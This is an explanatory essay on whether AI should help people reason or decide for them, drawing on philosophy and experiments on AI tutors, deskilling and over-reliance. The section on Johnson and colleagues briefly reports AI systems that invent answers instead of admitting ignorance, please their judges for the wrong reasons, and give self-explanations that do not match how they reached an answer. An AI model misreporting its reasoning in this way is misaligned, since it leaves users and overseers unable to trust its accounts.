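# Should AI help people become wiser, or be wise on their behalf?

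## Two aims for AI and human wisdom

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to think better themselves, by having it fetch facts, raise objections or ask questions, or they can have it reach a conclusion or decision for them. The first use is called augmentation and the second substitution. For much everyday work the choice between them depends on cost and accuracy, and few people mind having a calculator do their long division. The choice is harder when a task calls for wisdom, meaning good judgement about what to aim at and how to act where no rule or calculation settles the matter, including a sense of the limits of one's own knowledge. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and AI researchers have all written about this problem, which arises at very different scales, from a pupil's homework to proposals that an AI should work out what humanity ought to want.

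Suppose a woman has to decide whether her father should move into a care home. He is 84, lives alone, has fallen twice since the winter and says he wants to stay where he is. An AI system could help her in three ways. A questioning AI asks what her father enjoys about his days, what she fears most if he stays, and whether she would see it differently if her brother lived nearby, but it offers no opinion. A recommending AI reads the hospital letters, compares fees and inspection reports, and recommends one home, with reasons. A deciding AI, which she has put in charge of the arrangements, books the room, pays the deposit and tells her the moving date.

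The deciding AI may well find the best home of the three. But when the father asks his daughter why he has to go, she can only repeat the system's report. After an evening with the questioning AI, she could give him her own reasons, even if she had chosen a worse home. Tools for the questioning role exist at least as designs. The overview *design sketches for a more sensible world* describes "reflection scaffolding", a Socratic coach, alongside automated briefings that set out the facts relevant to a decision.

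### Manley's distinction

The philosopher David Manley made this kind of distinction in 2024 as a judge in an essay competition. In his closing remarks, published in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, he wrote that one goal is to improve human thinking. AI might help people understand their own values, reach new philosophical insights or reason better about institutions. A very different goal, he wrote, is to give AI systems wisdom of their own, or to have them reach philosophical conclusions on people's behalf.

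Manley added that a system can improve human thinking without being wise or philosophical itself. One of his examples was an entrant's proposal for an AI that maps the philosophical literature. Such a map could show a philosopher which objections nobody has answered, without assessing whether they succeed. The questioning AI can also work without much wisdom of its own. A printed list of questions from a good social worker would do part of its job, since most of the judgement comes from the woman who answers them. But someone has to choose the questions. Another of Manley's examples was a system to support government decisions. Its proposers, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley, want it to answer the questions people should have asked as well as the ones they did, and spotting those missed questions already takes a good deal of judgement.

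The entries left Manley more optimistic that developers could build AI systems that are wise in their own right, but hesitant about whether anyone should want them. His hesitation concerns legibility, or how well people can follow and check the reasoning behind a conclusion. One entrant, Oscar Delaney, argued that wisdom is more intuitive than reasoned and that other people have to take wise intuitions on faith, so developers should prefer careful reasoners whose justifications a human can check. Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize, also associated wisdom with illegibility. In his account, much of wisdom consists of applying past experience and inherited practice without searching through the alternatives each time.

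Manley disputed that this is what makes a judgement wise. Someone who makes arrows as her ancestors did acts wisely if she knows that many generations have improved the method and that she is unlikely to do better from scratch. Someone who copies the same method out of superstition will go on copying it after it stops working. Manley would want an AI with a talent for philosophy to give its whole chain of reasoning, and he noted that the more legible the chain, the more the output also improves human reasoning. So one system can serve both goals. The same recommendation can help the woman think, if she reads the AI's reasons and tests them against what she knows of her father, or replace her thinking, if she skips to the name of the home.

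### Three accounts of wisdom

How much of a decision a person can hand over depends partly on what wisdom is. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the organiser, Cotton-Barratt, gives a deliberately loose definition of wisdom as something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". In his example of a smart but unwise plan, each clever step follows well from the one before, but the original purpose is forgotten and the plan ends up in conflict with it. An AI trying to make the father's last years go well might find a care home vacancy within a week, negotiate the fee down and sell his house at a good price to pay for it, yet leave him safe but miserable forty miles from his friends. Wisdom also includes noticing bad assumptions in how a problem is framed. The question "Home or care home?", for instance, leaves out the option of a live-in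 carer.

This definition leaves open who does the thinking. If an AI makes fewer large mistakes than the woman does, she has a reason to let it decide, and Cotton-Barratt hopes that trusted automated advice would reduce how often people make choices they later regret. But he also lists unwise actions by AI systems among the dangers, and suggests that better understanding could help people agree on which parts of thinking they should not delegate. He asks what proofs, audits or track record would let people trust machine advice correctly. Of these, a track record fits his definition best, but it is hard to get for the most important decisions. For example, a family moves a father into care only once, large errors may take years to show, and nobody sees how the other choice would have gone.

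A second account comes from psychologists and computer scientists. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are those that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. The paper lists several sources of intractability, and the care decision has at least three. Safety and independence have no common scale. The move may change what the father wants, so neither his present nor his later preferences can simply settle the decision. And nobody can list all the ways the next five years might go, let alone assign probabilities to them.

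On this account, people cope with such problems through abilities at two levels. At the object level, they use strategies that yield candidate answers, such as rules of thumb ("prioritise family relationships"), stories about how things might unfold, and formal procedures like a risk score. These strategies need the right information, often conflict (as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost"), and stop working when conditions change. The higher level is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which people use to find missing information, choose among conflicting strategies and check whether the result is plausible. On the same account, the metacognition that matters most for wisdom includes intellectual humility, looking for other perspectives, balancing interests, and recognising how one situation differs from another.

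In their example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, realises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She calls in a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the case is so unusual that his knowledge may not apply, and then adopts his view. Johnson and colleagues count the whole sequence as wisdom, including the deference. By the same reasoning, the woman could wisely follow the AI's recommendation, provided she had some grounds for thinking it knew more than she did about the point in question. She can leave the risk score, and sometimes the verdict, to the AI, but she would need to judge for herself when to do so if the wisdom is to be hers.

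The authors want to build that same judgement into machines. They argue that AI systems are weak at it, often inventing an answer when they should admit ignorance, and that wiser metacognition would make them more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. Training on results alone would not achieve this, because a system can imitate a wise person's decisions and please its judges for the wrong reasons. They suggest rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its output are right, and say that any test of machine wisdom must judge the process as well as the outcome. But they report that recent research indicates language models confabulate when they explain themselves, giving accounts that do not match the processing behind the answer. This makes the process harder to judge, and it is also a problem for Manley's hopes for legibility. The woman can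 still check whether the stated reasons are good ones, but she cannot assume that they are why the system chose that home.

Johnson and colleagues expect AI to support human wisdom rather than replace it, at least in the medium term, because they think it will remain a tool that people use and will not act autonomously. They give no evidence for this, and it is in some tension with their opening remark that AI systems increasingly act as agents in the world. They also leave open whether mass use of wise AI would lead people to offload their metacognition and grow less wise, or would work as a kind of prosthesis.

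The oldest of the three accounts ties wisdom most closely to the person. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". It is a trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. General knowledge is not enough. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, and Aristotle observes that this is why young people can become good mathematicians but are not expected to have practical wisdom. Practical wisdom also depends on character, because a good choice requires right desire as well as true reasoning.

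On this view the woman can hand the AI the fees, the inspection reports and the arithmetic. She could even let it choose, and the choice might be right, but she would not be exercising her practical wisdom. Aristotle similarly says that a person who reaches the right action through a false step in reasoning has not deliberated well. She would also lose some of the experience that develops practical wisdom, which is one of several threats to it that critics of AI advice have raised. Still, Aristotle thinks it natural to entrust matters to whoever observes them well, and he credits Pericles with seeing what is good for people in general.

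An account that measures wisdom by results therefore permits substitution more readily than one that treats it as a trait of the person. On Cotton-Barratt's definition, what happens to the woman's own judgement matters only to the extent that it leads to later errors. That can still be a strong objection to handing decisions over, since people who have stopped practising may be unable to notice the machine's mistakes, but better machines could answer it. Aristotle's objection would apply even to a flawless adviser, because its user would still lack the capacity to judge well. *Imagining and building wise machines* takes a position somewhere between these two, in which how a decision is made matters but a machine could in principle carry out the good process.

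### Four functions to automate

Engineers faced a practical version of this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. Each function can have a different level of automation, so a system can do most of the information gathering but leave nearly all the choosing to a person.

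For choosing and acting, they use a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. Higher up, it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. At the next step it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the one after that it gives the person only a limited time to veto it. Near the top, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the tenth step it decides everything and ignores the person. The three ways of handling the care decision divide the work as follows.

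| Function | Questioning AI | Recommending AI | Deciding AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The woman, with prompts from the AI | Mostly the AI | The AI |
| Analysing it | The woman | The AI, with reasons she can read | The AI |
| Choosing | The woman | The AI suggests one home, the woman chooses | The AI |
| Acting | The woman | The woman | The AI, which informs her afterwards |

The model makes it easier to describe mixed cases. An AI briefing that assembles everything relevant and suggests nothing has a high level of automation in the top two rows and none in the bottom two. The woman formally makes the decision, but if the briefing omits her father's remark in spring that he would rather fall at home than be safe anywhere else, the omission may settle the matter before she starts to choose. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do as well as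 reducing their work.

Other human-factors researchers doubt how well schemes of this kind predict behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions often differ from real-life observations. They want research to move from constrained laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face. The four functions are useful for describing what an AI does in a decision, but experiments are needed to find out how the woman will behave once it does those things.

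### Means and ends

The model's four functions also don't include a separate one for setting the goal. An autopilot's designers already know that the aircraft should stay in the air and reach its destination, but in the care decision, working out the goal is half the difficulty.

Aristotle describes a clever bad man who calculates correctly, gets what he set out to get, and so brings a great evil on himself. Aristotle denies that he deliberated well, because his goal was bad. An AI can likewise choose the means to goals a person already holds, or it can shape the goals. This difference doesn't depend on how much the AI automates. Suppose the woman has thought hard, concluded that her father's safety comes first, and told the deciding AI to find the safest home she can afford. The AI does nearly all the work without changing her goals. The questioning AI decides nothing, but if five of its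 six questions are about falls, she may come to care more about her father's safety and less about his independence.

It is difficult to limit an AI to choosing means, because people rarely state their ends in full. Johnson and colleagues call specifying goals a prototypical intractable problem, because people leave assumptions unspoken and a goal fixed in advance may be wrong or go out of date. "Safe" could mean few falls, or it could mean that somebody notices when the father stops eating, and an AI that has to act on the word must pick a meaning. Johnson and colleagues also warn against fixing AI to today's values, which may be mistaken. They want both people and AI systems to develop their values by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

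One answer is to ask what the person would approve of on reflection. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, sets the goal that people make decisions "they'd endorse". It proposes, among other things, recommendation algorithms that serve users' considered values instead of short-term engagement. Approval on reflection is a reasonable test of means, since the woman can look back and say whether the home was what she wanted. It is a weaker test of ends, because a tool that has changed what she cares about has also changed the standard by which she will judge the result. Her father might also disagree with her, however carefully she has considered the decision.

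## A tutor that gives answers and a tutor that gives hints

A care decision has no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether using AI to make one improved or worsened a person's judgment. School mathematics has a fixed goal, and an exam without AI measures what a student can do alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues used such an exam to compare two AI tutors, one that gave answers on request and one that gave hints.

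### The school experiment

The experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

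Only the practice period differed between classes. In some classes, students had their textbook and notes. In others, each student had a laptop with a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In the rest, students had a hint tutor running on the same model. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the three groups were comparable. The researchers left the selective honours classes out of their main analysis.

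An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces the instructions given to both tutors. One practice problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For the plain chatbot, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who typed "what is the answer" usually got a full solution.

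For the hint tutor, they added the correct answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps to reach it, and the mistakes teachers expected, such as taking the slope of the first line to be 2. They told GPT-4 to ask what the student had done so far and what they found difficult, to reveal as little as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. GPT-4 could confirm a correct answer, but it had to ask for an explanation if the student had reached it without guidance.

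The table gives average scores as a percentage of full marks. The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the researchers' estimate of each tutor's effect.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had no AI. The estimate of the chatbot's harm depends somewhat on the method. A simple comparison of averages, which the researchers had registered in advance, gives an exam gap of 3.5 points (about 11%) instead of 5.4.

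Bastani and colleagues concluded that students were mostly copying the plain chatbot's answers. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its arithmetic slips hurt students' practice scores about as much as its faulty methods did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the slips. The message logs also fit this conclusion. Students with the plain chatbot usually began by pasting in the question or asking for the answer, while by the fourth session students with the hint tutor most often began with their own attempt. The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, because students did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot had tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem.

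The comparison does not isolate the effect of hints, because the hint tutor also had the correct solutions and the plain chatbot did not. The hint tutor prevented a loss in learning, but it left students no better at mathematics than a textbook did, despite their high practice scores. Other AI tutors have improved learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help, and only the ChatGPT hints produced significantly larger gains than no help. The broadcaster KQED reported on a small experiment at Harvard in which physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class.

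The Turkish students also misjudged their own learning. In a survey after each exam, those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse than others, though they had in fact done worse on the exam. Those who had used the hint tutor wrongly thought they had done better. The researchers did not test why, but one likely reason is that students took their success in practice as a sign of their own ability, when much of it came from the AI. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a review by four psychologists, lists as an open question whether people mistake an AI's output for their own thinking.

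### When the assistant disappears

The Turkish experiment did not include a chatbot that always gives correct answers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, an April 2026 preprint by Liu, Christian and colleagues, came close to testing one. It reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers gave GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, each problem with its solution, so that a participant could type "answer?" and get an accurate reply.

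In the first experiment, participants worked on twelve fraction problems with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed it without warning for three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

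Part of that gap may come from which participants the researchers excluded. They dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with an assistant could easily solve three. Of the 49 people excluded, 43 were in the control group. The second experiment avoided this problem with a short test at the start, before anyone had AI. The assisted group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a smaller but still significant difference. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the assisted group again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

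Performance fell in all three experiments, and persistence clearly fell in two. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. They add that people learn what they are capable of by working through difficulties alone, which could also help explain the Turkish students' misjudgement. But the sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. With no money at stake, some participants may also have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the assistant.

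The second experiment also gives some support for hints. Among participants with the assistant, 61% said they had used it mainly for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The answer-seekers and hint-seekers had started out about equally good at fractions. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues caution that the difference may not be causal. Participants who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no AI. Not using the assistant is unlikely to have improved their skills, so they were probably more motivated to begin with, and the hint-seekers may have been too. The Turkish experiment is better evidence on this point because its students did not choose their tutor.

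### When an ordinary chatbot helps

An ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that half scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

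The result differs from the Turkish one partly because the chatbot took over a different part of the work. The Turkish exam tested problem-solving, which students had left to the chatbot. The American test covered facts and concepts, and students most often used the AI to explain concepts. Students with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the AI freed time for the activity that the test rewarded.

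Contractor and Reyes also grouped the AI users by their chat logs. About half worked with the AI, mainly as a tutor, and their gains on the test lasted the week. About a third had it do the work, and their essays were better while they had the AI but no better once it was gone. As with the hint-seekers, the students themselves chose how to use the AI.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The Turkish students failed to acquire a skill, whereas deskilling is the loss of a skill people already have, through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. Some of the most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and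 colleagues compared how well 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres worked without AI before and after the centres introduced it.

In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports these figures and identifies no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

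The study was observational, and the fall could have other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, detection may vary with the season, or something else at the clinics may have changed. According to Cash and colleagues, chance determined which of the later patients got the AI. That would keep doctors from reserving it for particular patients, but it would not make the later patients comparable with the earlier ones. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

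Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They were using AI in some procedures and not in others during the same weeks, and may have looked less carefully when it was off. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed altogether. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI.

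Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Their own results are uncertain, because they measured polyps by size without confirming adenomas in the laboratory, and some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it.

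### Skills and basic capacities

Cash and colleagues see the Turkish and Polish studies as signs of a general pattern. People need practice to learn and keep skills such as arithmetic or flying, so handing all of that practice to an AI will "almost certainly" interfere with learning. They expect less harm to the basic cognitive abilities that all skills draw on, such as working memory and selective attention, mainly because these abilities are hard to change. For example, people who train on memory tasks get better at those tasks but barely improve at others.

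This argument is indirect. An ability that training cannot raise might still decline with long disuse, and nobody has yet followed heavy AI users for decades. The paper notes that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and it leaves open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect.

Johnson and colleagues put metacognition at the centre of their account of wisdom, so it matters whether metacognition is a skill or a basic ability. Cash and colleagues name it as a type of skill, alongside perceptual and motor skills, in their list of open questions. If they are right, their reassurance about basic abilities does not apply to metacognition, and people would need to keep judging for themselves what they know to stay good at it.

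### The calculator objection

Some skills are worth losing. Few adults can do long division quickly, and most are no worse off for it. New Scientist notes that Socrates distrusted reliance on writing, and that about 2,400 years later his fears seem misplaced. If a tool is dependable and always at hand, people can spend the time they once spent practising on something more useful. On this view, the Turkish exam was artificial because it tested students without the chatbot they will have in later life.

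This is a good objection for skills that serve only to produce an answer, but many skills have further uses. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who has not mastered fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a device that can add fractions. An accountant who forgets long division has already used it to learn later maths. The objection is therefore stronger for adults who let a skill lapse than for children who never learn it.

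Bastani and colleagues argue that a chatbot differs from a calculator because it can take over a much wider range of intellectual work and because it is often wrong. How often it is wrong depends on the model and the task, and GPT-4 is old enough that its 51% score is a poor guide to how current models do on school mathematics. But the calculator objection still fails wherever people are supposed to catch an AI's mistakes and have lost the skill they need to do so.

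Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. A student can test the chatbot's line by putting x = −2 and y = 3 into 2x − 3y + 13, which gives −4 − 9 + 13 = 0, so the line passes through the point. The student needs to know what an equation of a line means, but not how to derive one. A doctor can likewise look again at a spot the AI has marked. But omissions are generally hard to check, because the checker has to know what should have been there. If the AI misses a polyp, no mark appears, and only a doctor who can find polyps unaided is likely to notice.

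Software engineers may face the same difficulty. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which engineers used an AI assistant to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. On a later test without the assistant, they scored substantially worse than engineers who had learned unaided. An engineer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but would need to know the library to notice risky behavior in a case nobody tested.

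Not everyone has to keep every skill. A hospital could have some of its doctors work regularly without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration has similarly advised pilots to rely less on the autopilot so that they can take over when it fails. Cash and colleagues ask whether refresher training could maintain skills, and how often people would need it. But someone has to notice that a skill is fading, and the Turkish students did not notice that they had failed to learn.

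### From fractions to judgement

Evan Risko, one of the four psychologists, told Time (2026) that AI is beginning to reach "the things we thought were cognitively ours". The evidence so far comes mostly from tasks with a correct answer. An experiment by Melumad and Yun, which Cash and colleagues describe, tested something closer to judgement. Participants learned about a topic through a web search or an AI, then wrote advice to a friend without using either. The AI users' advice was shorter and less personal, and raters found it less helpful. The woman who can only repeat an AI's report to her father is in a similar position to the AI users.

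Aristotle's view that practical wisdom grows through experience gives a reason to expect the same pattern in judgement, but the size of the effect could differ greatly. A student who does twenty problems soon learns which answers were wrong, whereas difficult family decisions give little such feedback. People probably learn more slowly from making them, so they may lose little by delegating one. Someone who delegated hundreds of smaller decisions might lose more, and no exam would reveal the loss. Philosophers disagree about whether people can lose moral skill in this way.

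The hint tutor's success is also harder to reproduce outside mathematics. Teachers had written notes giving the solution to every problem and the mistakes students were likely to make, so GPT-4 could choose hints that would move a student forward. Nobody can write such notes for the care decision, so an AI that asks questions would have to choose them without a correct answer to work from.

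## Reasoning with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Someone who always has a chatbot available may never need to work without it, but she will need to notice when it is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, that tested how well people do this. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

Participants solved seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) gives an example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

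Some participants could consult a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared next to each problem. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. Either way, it added a short explanation and sounded confident.

### Following wrong answers

In the first laboratory experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

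Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Participants whose chatbot was wrong on more problems were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender. A person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and it replaces both their intuition and their deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people use an external aid to reduce mental effort but keep control of the reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator. When a participant consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender if the participant followed the answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and solved the problem. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these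 cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the rest, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong.

This count probably overstates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are already tempted to give, so someone who thought of 10 cents herself and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because the experiment randomized who had a chatbot and when it was wrong. The fall means some people gave up, or never looked for, a right answer they would have found alone.

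The puzzles also bear on the hope that people can check AI answers they could not have produced themselves. Checking the price of the ball takes one addition, yet participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each problem. The limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the time limit, participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the problems when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. These participants had chosen to use it, so they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

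In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still solved only 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

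Because payment and feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Feedback is harder than payment to provide in ordinary life. A woman who follows an AI's mistaken advice about her father's care will not learn a moment later that it was wrong.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did well on a reasoning test or enjoyed thinking hard were less affected by its mistakes.

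### How often the AI has to be right

The three accuracy figures from the first experiment allow a simple calculation. Let *p* be the share of problems on which the chatbot is right. The average accuracy of people with access is then 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*), or 31.5 + 39.5*p*. Access raises average accuracy if this is more than the 45.8% that people achieved alone:

31.5 + 39.5*p* > 45.8, so *p* > 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

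A right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14, so a chatbot that was right on only 37 problems in 100 would have helped slightly on average. The same calculation for the third experiment gives the other two break-even points in the table.

| Participants | Accuracy without AI | With correct AI | With wrong AI | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
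| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even point is highest for the people who received payment and feedback because they did much better than the others without the chatbot, so they had less to gain from it.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable chatbot the same way. But someone whose chatbot was right 95% of the time would probably check it less and miss more of its mistakes. An average also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for medical or financial advice.

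Even with these reservations, relying on a good chatbot can be sensible overall. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, the figures from the first experiment imply that people would average 69% accuracy, far above what they managed alone. But on the 5% of problems it got wrong, they would do worse than without it, and they might not feel any less sure. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer, and the ratings did not differ significantly between problems the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. Participants were still more often right when they felt surer.

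Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Their experiments lasted a single session, so the results are evidence that people overlook mistakes, but not that people lose the ability to spot them. Payment and feedback doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, so many must have been able to spot mistakes without using that ability. Years of mostly correct answers might weaken it, which is also the fear about doctors who stop searching for polyps unaided.

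*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) argues that puzzles without context may miss the kind of reflection people need in messier decisions. But a similar pattern has appeared in professional work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which consultants with generative AI worked about 25% faster than those without it on tasks within its abilities. On a task just outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

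### Saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured how AI affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and some participants could also get an answer from an AI.

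In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to every question without anyone asking for it. Unpaid participants then declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. Among participants not paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and those with it 9.2%. So the AI led people away from answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as filling gaps with bad guesses. In the one experiment that measured confidence, those not paid for accuracy rated theirs at about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

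Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. If the AI had been right, people might have said "I don't know" less often simply because they had learned the answer, and accepting good advice is usually sensible. They therefore asked about details that seldom appear in online text and used a model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all the questions wrong. In four of the five experiments, they showed participants the model's recorded wrong answers.

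This design cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots, all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. The participants also had no warning that this AI was bad at film details, so someone whose own chatbot is usually right could reasonably have trusted this one, even when it was wrong.

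Money made people somewhat more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, participants with AI consulted it less often than unpaid participants did, but they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without AI. Only 16% of their answers were right, and they lost about 6 cents per question on average. Participants without AI lost about half a cent.

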